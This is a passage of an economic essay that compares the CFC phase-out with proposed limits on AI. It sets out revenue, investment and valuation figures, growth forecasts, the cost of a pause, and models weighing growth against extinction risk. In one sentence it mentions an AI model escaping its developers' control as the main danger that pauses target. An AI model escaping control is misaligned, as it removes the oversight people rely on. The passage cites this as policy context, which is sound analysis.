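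Estimates over such long periods depend on the discount rate, the percentage by which analysts reduce the value of a cost or benefit for each year until it occurs. At 2%, a dollar of benefit a century away counts as 14 cents today, and at 7% it counts as about a tenth of a cent. Most of the costs would come early and most of the avoided cancers late, so a low rate favours the treaty. Sunstein describes the EPA's rate as relatively low. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, explains that the administration adopted a principle of neutrality between generations, after which any reasonable comparison overwhelmingly favoured regulation. The benefits would still have exceeded the costs if they had been a hundredth as large.

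The president's Council of Economic Advisers concluded in its own study that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, using either the industry's cost estimate or the EPA's. Sunstein reports no separate cost figure from the Council. The study mattered because officials in the White House budget office had been sceptical of strict limits, and a senior participant in the negotiations called it a major break.

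Two later figures are much higher. Before the 1996 deadline, Lieberman predicted in *The High Cost of Cool* that the full phase-out would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. Sunstein, building on a 1997 Canadian study, gives a rough worldwide cost of $235 billion between 1987 and 2060.

| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Reported discount rate | Cost |
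|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry lobby, 1987 | United States, freeze | 1988–2000 | None | $1 billion |
| Industry lobby, later | United States, 50% cut | To 2010 | None | $5.5 billion |
| EPA | United States, 1987 treaty | Health effects to 2165 | "Relatively low" | $21 billion (1985 dollars) |
| Lieberman | US cooling, full phase-out | Ten years | None | $44.5–99.4 billion |
| Sunstein, from a Canadian study | World | 1987–2060 | None | $235 billion |

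The worldwide figure averages $3.2 billion a year, or more if the total is discounted. This is about twice what buyers spent on CFCs in 1986 and about 0.02% of that year's world output. The forgone benefit therefore seems to have been larger than the CFC market but very small relative to the world economy. It was also below the ceiling of $5 billion to $11 billion a year for replacing every kilogram of CFC-11 and CFC-12 with an expensive chemical, which is to be expected if many users found cheaper alternatives.

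None of these figures is a full account of what people actually spent. Sunstein says no such account exists for the whole world, but that new technology made the cost to the United States lower than the EPA had expected. Prices provide a partial check. Dugoua cites a 1983 forecast that merely holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. In 1990, with a freeze at the 1986 level in force, CFCs sold for about 69 cents a pound before tax, and the new tax only tripled the price. A freeze at the 1980 level would have been tighter, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

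Official forecasts of what a regulation will cost are more often too high than too low. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, checked 25 environmental and workplace safety rules and found that the forecast cost was too high for 12 and too low for six. The forecast was often too high because the rule reduced pollution by less than planned, which made it cheaper but also less useful. That can't explain the overestimate for CFCs, because the cuts went further than the 1987 treaty required.

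*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) argues that forecasts can turn out too high without being biased. Suppose that a phase-out has a 90% chance of costing $1 billion and a 10% chance of costing $11 billion, because the only good substitute might prove toxic. An unbiased forecast would be the average, $2 billion, which is double the actual cost nine times out of ten. Du Pont's failed solvent shows that a bad outcome was a real risk with CFCs, and governments that saw the phase-out go well could easily have been less lucky.

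Some companies even saved money. According to the EPA fact sheet, by 2000 owners had replaced or converted 45% of the large chillers that used CFCs, and the more efficient equipment saved them $480 million a year in electricity. That figure overstates what they gained from the phase-out, because new chillers cost money and many owners would have bought more efficient ones eventually. One of the EPA's examples, a department store that cut its energy use by 25%, had replaced its lighting at the same time.

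### The critics' case

In *Doomsday Déjà Vu*, Lieberman (1998) argued that the phase-out had been expensive and largely unnecessary. The paper was published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation. The critics' strongest figure is Lieberman's earlier forecast, which works out at a cost of $4.5 billion to $10 billion a year for cooling alone. That is at least 18 times the industry's yearly figure for the 50% cut in all uses.

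A full ban should certainly cost more than a half cut. If the demand curve is a straight line, it would cost four times as much, or about $1 billion a year on the industry's figures. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from the speed of the phase-out, since owners who have to scrap or convert working machines lose far more than owners who can wait to replace them.

But American owners of cooling equipment would probably have spent $7 billion to $9 billion a year on new machines anyway. Lieberman's forecast would measure the forgone benefit only if the ban had added roughly that much to normal spending. This did not happen with chillers, almost half of which still ran on CFCs in 2002.

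The evidence on cars is weaker. Lieberman lists vehicle air conditioners first among the costs, and in 1988 an analyst for the American carmakers' association warned that a quick phase-out could cause problems for people with older cars. Those drivers did pay more to recharge their air conditioners, but part of what they paid was the CFC tax, which was a transfer to the government rather than a loss to the country.

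Even if Lieberman's highest figure were correct, it would be less than 3% of the benefits the EPA expected. His case therefore depends on his other claim, that the danger was greatly exaggerated. He was right that some press coverage was wrong, including reports that ultraviolet light had blinded rabbits in Patagonia. He also pointed out that by 1998 nobody had established a long-term increase in ultraviolet radiation or in skin cancer due to ozone loss.

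The EPA's estimate, however, was mostly of cancers that would have occurred much later if CFC use had kept growing, so the lack of measurable harm in 1998 is little evidence against it. Lieberman calculated that the worst case would expose people to about 10% more ultraviolet, the same as moving 60 miles closer to the equator. But the EPA projected that without controls, half the ozone layer would be gone by 2100, compared with about 1% under the treaty.

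## What AI is worth now and what it is expected to add

When people say what AI is worth, they may mean any of four things. Revenue is what AI companies earn from customers, the counterpart of CFC sales. Investment is what companies spend on chips and data centres in the hope of earning more later. A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company. The gain to the economy is the extra value AI creates for everyone, minus the cost of providing it.

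Limiting AI would mean giving up part of the gain to the economy. That gain is also the hardest of the four to measure, so the figures in headlines are usually for the other three.

### Revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $27 billion in revenue from July to September 2026. Anthropic's share was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which takes the figure from the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI is private and does not publish accounts. The $10 billion figure for its revenue comes from one unnamed person, whom Bloomberg quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The two companies have also calculated revenue differently in the past, so the total is rough.

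Anthropic's annual figures are the most reliable numbers on any leading AI developer, because American law requires a company offering shares to the public to include audited annual accounts in its filing. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026) gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. The quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited, although investors can sue over serious misstatements in them.

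EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue (the latest pace of sales projected over 12 months) of about $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier. This fits the company's reported forecast of nearly $13 billion for the last quarter of the year. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027.

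Profits are harder to interpret than revenue. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, about five times its revenue, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). Anthropic had borrowed by issuing notes that would later convert into shares. When investors valued the company more highly, the value of those notes rose too, and Anthropic recorded the increase as a loss.

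Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes such charges, was only $693 million for the half year. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable because it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over those six months. The company then made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

OpenAI's operating loss in the same quarter was $13.5 billion, according to IT之家's *比最初预测高 80%！OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information. It spent about $23.50 for every $10 it earned. Some of that spending went to developing future models, which is closer to an investment than a running cost. But if OpenAI charges its current users less than it costs to serve them, investors are paying for part of the benefit those users get.

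At the third-quarter pace, the two companies' revenue is $108 billion a year, about 65 times CFC makers' sales in 1986. But the world economy has grown about eightfold in dollars since then, to roughly $120 trillion. The two companies' revenue is about 0.09% of world output, compared with 0.01% for CFCs in 1986. That eight- or ninefold gap is far smaller than the gap between CFC sales and Nvidia's stock value. The gap in revenue would be somewhat larger if the total included Google, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers, and it will soon be much larger if OpenAI's forecast for 2027 is right.

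### Investment

Companies are spending far more on AI infrastructure than AI developers earn. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at just over $210 billion, apparently because it includes more of the equipment that Amazon leases. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks their spending will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027.

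The totals include some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, for example, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending in the third quarter. The totals also leave out other large investors. SpaceX, which has merged with xAI, plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

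Much of this money goes to Nvidia, which reported unaudited sales of $115.8 billion for the three months to late October, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Large cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of the data-centre products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

The cloud companies then rent computing power to AI developers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than half its revenue. Adding Nvidia's sales, the cloud companies' investment and the developers' revenue would therefore count some of the same chips three times. The refrigerant industry's claim to contribute $158 billion to the American economy included similar repeated counting.

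Some of the money also goes from suppliers back to their customers. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that bought $26 billion in Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside its stock-market listing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). When a supplier funds its own customer, demand looks stronger than it would if the customer had to find the money elsewhere.

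Investment in AI is a cost and a poor measure of AI's benefit. GDP counts a new data centre in the year a company builds it, even if nobody uses it. A building boom can therefore raise growth for a few years even if AI makes nobody more productive. Companies may also invest because they fear losing their existing business to a competitor. In that case, high spending is weak evidence of how much AI will add.

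Investors have started to worry about this. Over the 12 months to September, the four companies had $62 billion in cash left after operating costs and capital spending, 70% less than a year before. They lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after publishing their third-quarter results. The equipment must also pay for itself fairly quickly. Google says its servers and networking equipment generally last six years.

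### Valuations

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It was the first listing of a company whose main business is frontier AI, although SpaceX had gone public in June and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in its IPO, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, and closed the day just above $97. By 1 December the company's value had fallen back to about $1.5 trillion, according to the news agency dpa-AFX in *Presse* (2026).

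OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion in its latest private funding round, up from $852 billion in March. The company had first hoped for about $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, confirmed the $1.25 trillion valuation on television, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026).

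| Quantity | Latest figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Audited accounts |
| Anthropic's revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
| OpenAI's revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| Nvidia's sales, August–October 2026 | $115.8 billion | Company report, unaudited |
| Capital spending of four cloud companies, July–September 2026 | $207–210 billion | Company reports, added up by analysts |
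| Anthropic's valuation, 1 December 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | Share price |
| OpenAI's valuation, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | Private sale, confirmed by OpenAI |

In principle, a company is worth the sum of its expected future profits, after discounting:

*V* = *π*₁/(1 + *r*) + *π*₂/(1 + *r*)² + *π*₃/(1 + *r*)³ + …

Here *π*₁ is the profit investors expect next year, *π*₂ the profit the year after, and so on. The discount rate *r* is the yearly return they want for waiting and taking risks. If profits grow at a steady rate *g*, the sum simplifies to *V* = *π*₁/(*r* − *g*).

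Suppose investors want a return of 10% and expect profits to grow by 4% a year. For Anthropic to be worth $1.5 trillion, it would need a profit of $90 billion next year. If it made nothing until 2032, it would need a profit of about $145 billion that year to be worth the same today. That is a lot for a company that now roughly breaks even, though Nvidia made $65 billion in its latest quarter.

Small changes in these assumptions change the result a lot. If investors expected growth of 5% instead of 4%, the same first-year profit would be worth 20% more. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that in October some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances. That 25% cut did not reflect an equal fall in AI's usefulness.

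Even an accurate valuation would measure only private profit, which can be larger than the benefit to society. If an AI company takes $10 billion a year in profit from a rival with a barely better product, it gains about $100 billion in value at a 10% discount rate, the rival loses the same amount, and society gains almost nothing. Some of this is probably happening already. Business Standard writes that Google's AI model is cannibalising the company's own search business, and that people who see an AI summary click through to other websites on only 8% of visits.

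A share price also leaves out most of the harm a company might do to other people. In Anthropic's prospectus, 94 of the 335 pages cover risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so even a well-informed investor has little financial reason to mark down the shares for a disaster that would do far more harm to everyone else.

Most useful inventions bring their inventors much less profit than they bring society in benefits, because competitors copy them and prices fall. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created in the second half of the 20th century, and that buyers received almost all the rest. If AI follows this pattern, the valuations of AI companies greatly understate what AI will add.

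The valuations are therefore compatible with very different beliefs about the economy. On the same assumptions as before, Anthropic and OpenAI would together need about $265 billion in profit in 2032 to justify a combined valuation of $2.75 trillion. If their profit were 20% of the value they created, AI would have to add about $1.3 trillion a year, or 0.8% of a world economy that might produce $160 trillion by then. If it were 2%, AI would have to add about $13 trillion, or 8%. Investors could pay today's prices without expecting AI to transform the economy, so the prices are weak evidence that it will.

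### Whether AI is a general-purpose technology

Forecasts of large gains from AI often rest on the idea that it is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), who introduced the term in *General Purpose Technologies*, wrote that such a technology is pervasive (used in many industries), has a lot of room for technical improvement, and makes invention more productive in the industries that use it, an effect they called innovational complementarities. Electric motors, for example, allowed manufacturers to design new kinds of factories.

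AI is already widespread. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Friar, and Anthropic says that more than half of the 500 largest American companies by revenue each paid it at least $100,000 over the past year. But AI is used less deeply than these numbers suggest. $100,000 is trivial for a company with tens of billions in sales, and five unnamed customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

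AI most clearly meets the second criterion. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Newer models can also do things GPT-3.5 could not. By contrast, the CFC-12 that factories made in 1986 was the same molecule they had sold in the 1930s.

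The evidence on innovational complementarities is thinner. Anthropic says that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 90% of the code its staff added in September 2026. This shows that AI can help improve AI, but a general-purpose technology has to help other industries improve too. Many biologists use AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, but it will take years to find out how many new medicines result. AI probably qualifies as a general-purpose technology, but nobody can yet tell whether it will matter as much as electricity did.

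Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also explained why the developer of a general-purpose technology tends to receive too little of the value it creates. When a drug company uses AI to invent a medicine, it keeps most of the profit, so the AI developer has less reason to improve its models than society would want. The drug company also ignores the benefit its demand brings to other users of AI. This is a reason to expect the economy to gain more from AI than developers make in profit, as long as harm from AI doesn't cancel out the gain.

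### Why measured productivity lags

Productivity statistics usually respond slowly to a general-purpose technology. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) traces how long American factories took to benefit from electricity. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. At first, owners replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had given each machine its own motor and laid out their buildings around the flow of work.

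The way statisticians count output makes the delay look worse than it is. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out that companies have to invest in training, new procedures and reorganisation before a technology pays off, and that most of this investment is not counted as output. If a company pays employees $1 million to reorganise its customer service around AI, their hours count as input but the better-organised department does not count as output, so measured productivity falls. Later, the department handles more customers with the same staff, and measured productivity rises by more than actual productivity.

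Weak productivity figures in the early years are therefore consistent with AI eventually bringing large gains or proving a disappointment. To tell which is happening, economists have to look at how AI changes particular kinds of work.

### Forecasts of growth

The low forecasts mostly descend from a calculation by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, used a result called Hulten's theorem. It implies that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by roughly

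share of the economy those tasks make up × average cost saving on them

An earlier study found that AI could affect about 20% of the work Americans do. Acemoglu assumed that companies could profitably use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of the economy. Experiments with writers and customer service agents suggested average labour savings of 27%. Labour is just over half of the cost of production, so the total cost of these tasks would fall by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade. Companies would also invest more, so GDP would rise by about 1%.

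The theorem is uncontroversial for small changes, and most of the disagreement is about the numbers that go into it. Acemoglu took the 23% from research on computer vision, where installing a system can cost more than the labour it saves. That figure may be too low for chatbots that a company can rent by the month. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, applied the same formula with other published estimates and found extra productivity growth of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, about ten times Acemoglu's yearly figure.

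Acemoglu also left out new products and scientific discoveries, which he did not expect to matter much within ten years. People who hope AI will cure diseases are counting on such products and discoveries.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published a somewhat higher forecast in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). It assumes that AI could substantially affect about 40% of the economy and that companies adopt it gradually. On these assumptions, AI would raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The boost to growth peaks in the early 2030s at about 0.2 percentage points a year and then fades, because the model treats the labour saved by AI as a one-time gain.

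International institutions have given wider ranges. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update* of January 2026 suggested that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term, depending on how fast countries adopt it and how well prepared they are. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies* (2025) that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain over a decade. At the top of that range, which assumes faster adoption and more capable AI, an hour's work would produce about 14% more after ten years than without AI.

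Models of explosive growth assume instead that AI will eventually be able to do almost everything human workers do. In standard growth models, output depends on capital and labour, and capital accumulates much faster than the population grows. If a company doubles its machines but not its workers, its output much less than doubles. But if AI can do the workers' jobs, companies can build more labour as well. Doubling both machines and AI workers doubles output, which pays for still more of both.

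As an invented example, suppose building enough computing capacity for one AI worker costs $50,000, and that worker then produces $25,000 a year after running costs. If owners reinvest half of that, the AI workforce grows by 25% a year. If AI workers also do research that makes the next generation cheaper or more productive, growth keeps speeding up.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu used this reasoning to argue that growth could become about ten times faster, reaching roughly 30% a year. At that rate the economy would double in less than three years. They considered nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical resources, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. But they concluded only that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, and they cautioned against high confidence in it. Economists and AI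 researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, later built a simulation called GATE (2025) that links spending on computing power to automation and growth.

The best objection is that some tasks will slow down all the others. A new drug still needs clinical trials even if AI designs it in an afternoon. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which automation continues across all sectors, including research, but output depends heavily on the tasks that remain slow. Growth accelerates in the model, but so gradually that output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060.

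| Forecast | Extra output | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 1% of US GDP after ten years | AI profitably affects 4.6% of the economy |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 1.5% of US GDP by 2035 | Wider use, but savings that level off |
| Jones and Tonetti | 4% by 2040, 19% by 2060 | Broad automation, held back by slow tasks |
| IMF | 0.1–0.8 points of world growth a year | Speed of adoption and countries' readiness |
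| OECD | 0.4–1.3 points of US labour productivity growth a year | Speed of adoption and AI's abilities |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Growth of about 30% a year | AI replaces nearly all human labour |

Averaging these forecasts would make little sense because they are about different technologies. Acemoglu estimated what tools like those of 2024 would do within a decade, while Erdil and Besiroglu asked what would happen if someone built AI that could replace people almost everywhere. Acemoglu's estimate could be right about the tools he studied and still be far too low for the 2030s, since AI has already improved a great deal. But for the highest forecasts to come true, the slow tasks would have to speed up as well as AI getting better, and the models that predict explosive growth mostly assume that they will.

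### Gains so far

The most direct evidence of large gains comes from consumers. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give up generative AI for a month. Users' average answer was $98. Across about 82 million users, this implies a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024, far more than AI developers earned that year. The surplus equals about 0.3% of American GDP, although GDP does not include it. Such survey answers can be too high, since people may name a large sum for a service they could replace fairly easily with a search engine.

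The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The State of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with several steps), up from 27% the year before. But only 37% of companies said that AI had affected their profits at all, no more than in the previous survey.

Profits are an imperfect test of whether AI is useful. If every insurer uses AI to handle claims more cheaply, competition will push premiums down and customers will get most of the benefit. The survey also relies on what managers believe about their own companies, and counts a small effect on profit the same as a large one. Still, companies saving a lot of money would probably notice before their competitors caught up. The flat figure suggests that most companies have so far found it easier to adopt AI than to profit from it.

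Programming should be one of the first kinds of work to show a clear benefit, because AI is unusually good at it and programmers adopted it early. *AI Boosts Worker Productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase correspondingly.

One would expect this pattern if slow tasks hold back fast ones. Before releasing a program, people also have to decide what it should do, check the code and fix what breaks. If writing code made up 36% of the work on a release and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by about 30%. Even instantaneous coding would raise them by only 56%.

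The lack of extra downloads casts more doubt on the optimistic forecasts, because it suggests that many of the additional releases were not very useful. But people have limited time to try new software, and download counts exclude programs that companies write for their own use. Companies may also get better at turning code into products as they reorganise, just as factories learned to make better use of electric motors. For now, the measured gains are closer to the low forecasts than to the high ones.

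## What a limit on AI would give up

How much of AI's value a limit would remove depends on what the limit covers and how long it lasts.

### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | What people keep | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on training more capable models | Existing models and new products built on them | Better models, until some time after the pause ends |
| Permanent capability cap | Existing models and any others below the cap | Everything that needs a more capable model |
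| Ban on particular uses | AI for everything else, including better models | AI's advantage over the next best method in the banned uses |
| Ban on AI as such | Other software and human labour | All of AI's benefits, including those they already have |

During a pause on training, customers might at first get more out of AI, because companies could use their research computers to serve them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that normally uses 50% of its computing power to develop better models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. In the model, the value of the company's services rises with the square root of the computing power used to provide them. Using all of the company's computing power to serve customers would therefore immediately make the services about 49% more valuable (√(1/0.45) ≈ 1.49). But that would leave none for safety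 research, which is a large part of the reason for pausing.

Under a limit on AI, people could keep using existing models only if those models were safe enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, mainly restricts training, but it says governments would also have to control how people run models if someone had already trained one that could cause a catastrophe. A later pause would leave people with better models, but governments would be more likely to have to restrict their use.

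A permanent cap gives up as much as a pause at first, but the loss grows as the gap widens between what people have and what they could have had. Much of the value of existing models probably still lies ahead, since companies may need years to reorganise around them, as factories did with electric motors. Companies could still do this under a cap. They could also make models of the same ability cheaper to run, unless the cap came with restrictions on research, as in MIRI's draft.

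The cost of banning a use depends on the alternative. If an insurer can process a claim with AI for $2 or with a human clerk for $10, a ban costs $8 a claim, plus or minus any difference in quality. With CFCs, limiting total use was cheaper than banning one use, because a kilogram did about the same damage wherever it came from. Some uses of AI are much more dangerous than others, so banning the worst could remove a lot of risk at little cost. But such bans would not stop a company from building a model that escapes its control, which is the main danger that pauses and caps are meant to prevent.

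A ban on AI as such would take away benefits people already have. These include consumer surplus, which was about $97 billion for Americans in 2024, and whatever companies save by using AI. Companies would also have to pay to go back to their old methods. Their AI chips would lose most of their value, but adding that drop to the total would count the same loss twice, because the chips' value comes from the services they provide. None of the proposals described earlier goes this far.

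### The cost of a delay

For a temporary limit, a simple formula gives a rough estimate. Let *B* be the full yearly gain that AI would eventually bring (earlier, *B* stood for the harm a limit averts). A share *s* of this gain depends on what the limit blocks, and the limit delays that share by *D* years. Without discounting, the loss is about

*D* × *s* × *B*

To see why, suppose the blocked part of AI would have added $100 billion in its first year, $200 billion in its second, and so on up to $500 billion in the fifth year and every year after that. A two-year delay pushes all of these amounts back, so over the first seven years people get $1.5 trillion instead of $2.5 trillion. From then on the delay makes no difference. The loss is $1 trillion, or two years of the full $500 billion. If companies adopted AI more slowly, the loss would be spread over more years but the total would be the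 same.

World output is about $120 trillion a year. Suppose that AI would eventually add 1% to it, that a fifth of the gain depends on the blocked models, and that the limit delays those models by two years:

2 × 0.2 × $1.2 trillion = $0.48 trillion

If AI would add 7%, the loss is $3.36 trillion.

The smaller of these losses is about twice Sunstein's rough figure of $235 billion for the worldwide cost of giving up CFCs, and the larger is about 14 times that figure. If Sunstein's figure is in late-1990s prices, it would be roughly twice as high in today's money, about the same as the smaller AI loss. The smaller loss is 0.4% of one year's world output, and the larger is 2.8%. By comparison, the EPA expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the United States about 0.5% of one year's GDP.

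The cost of a two-year delay could therefore be close to that of the CFC phase-out, although AI companies already earn far more than CFC makers did. People would feel the loss from AI more because it would come much faster. The cost of replacing CFCs averaged about 0.02% of 1986 world output a year over seven decades. If the AI loss all fell within two years, it would be 0.2% or 1.4% of output a year.

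The results depend heavily on *s*, which nobody has measured and which is linked to *B*. Acemoglu's forecast of about 1% is for tools like those of 2024, so a pause on better models would remove little of that gain. A gain of 7% would probably come mostly from systems not yet built. With that gain and an *s* of 0.9, the two-year delay would cost $15 trillion. People who expect larger gains from AI should therefore also expect a pause to remove a larger share of those gains.

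The delay *D* can also differ from the length of the pause. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, so a company can do research faster when it resumes. Without a pause, AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything takes 18 months to develop. Gan's equations imply that a 12-month pause at the start delays it by only about five months, although the first improvements arrive the full 12 months late. Catching up this quickly could itself be dangerous. It would be impossible if the pause stopped companies from making new training chips.

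A country that pauses alone may also lose its lead, a loss the formula leaves out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models pauses by rival countries. In its model, the leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, largely because the model assumes the follower would need 12 months to catch up.

### Where the formula fails

With a permanent cap, *D* is infinite and so is the undiscounted loss. A finite estimate requires discounting future losses, as in company valuations. If the discount rate is 5% and the lost benefit grows by 2% a year along with the economy, the present value of the loss is *s* × *B* divided by 0.03. This is $8 trillion for the 1% gain and $56 trillion for the 7% gain, each about 17 times the cost of a two-year delay. These figures are too low if *s* rises over time as the cap rules out better and better models.

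The formula also assumes that AI's gain eventually levels off. If AI instead raises the growth rate permanently, output never catches up after a delay. For example, if AI would raise world growth from 3% to 4% a year, a two-year delay would leave output about 1.9% lower in every later year. That is $2.3 trillion a year at today's output, and more as the economy grows.

With explosive growth of 30% a year, output after the delay would be 37% lower than it would have been on the same date, but people would reach any given level of income less than two years later than without the delay. How much this loss matters depends on how much extra money is worth to people who are already very rich.

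Output figures don't count the people who die while medical advances are delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 124 million over two years, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). If the delayed AI would have prevented 1% of these deaths, the delay would result in 1.24 million more deaths. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which would put the loss at $12 trillion, almost four times the larger loss of output calculated above. Governments of poorer countries would use lower values, and new treatments would take time to reach patients, but lost lives could still make up most of the cost.

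### Growth against the risk of extinction

Several economists have modelled how much risk would be worth accepting in return for AI's benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with people who can run an advanced AI for as many years as they like. Each year it raises consumption by a rate *g*, but it also has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as

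*δ* × *v* < *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, that risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so people should run the AI. At a risk of 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, so they should never start. Jones says these risk figures are made up and were chosen to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

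If people do run the AI, they get richer, and *v* rises because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra money. With a 1% yearly risk, they should stop when *v* reaches 10. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra income loses value, which economists describe with *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, each doubling of income improves a person's life by the same amount. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

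| *γ* | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When *γ* is above 1, there is a ceiling on how much money can improve a person's life. If *γ* is 2, on a scale where death is 0 and the average American's life today is 6, even infinite wealth would raise that life only to 7. A person who would otherwise stay at 6 should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to get infinite wealth. In Jones's fuller model, the highest acceptable chance is only about 7%, because people would get 2% richer each year even without AI.

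If *γ* is 1, there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1. With those values, even a forecast of explosive growth is a weak reason to accept a substantial risk of extinction.

Longer lives are a much stronger reason to accept risk from AI than economic growth is. Suppose AI raised growth to 10% and also halved the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With *γ* = 2, the largest one-time risk worth accepting would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because in the model an extra year of life doesn't lose value the way extra income does. A limit that exempted medical AI, as MIRI's draft does, might preserve some of the cures that Amodei hopes for, depending on how many need more general systems.

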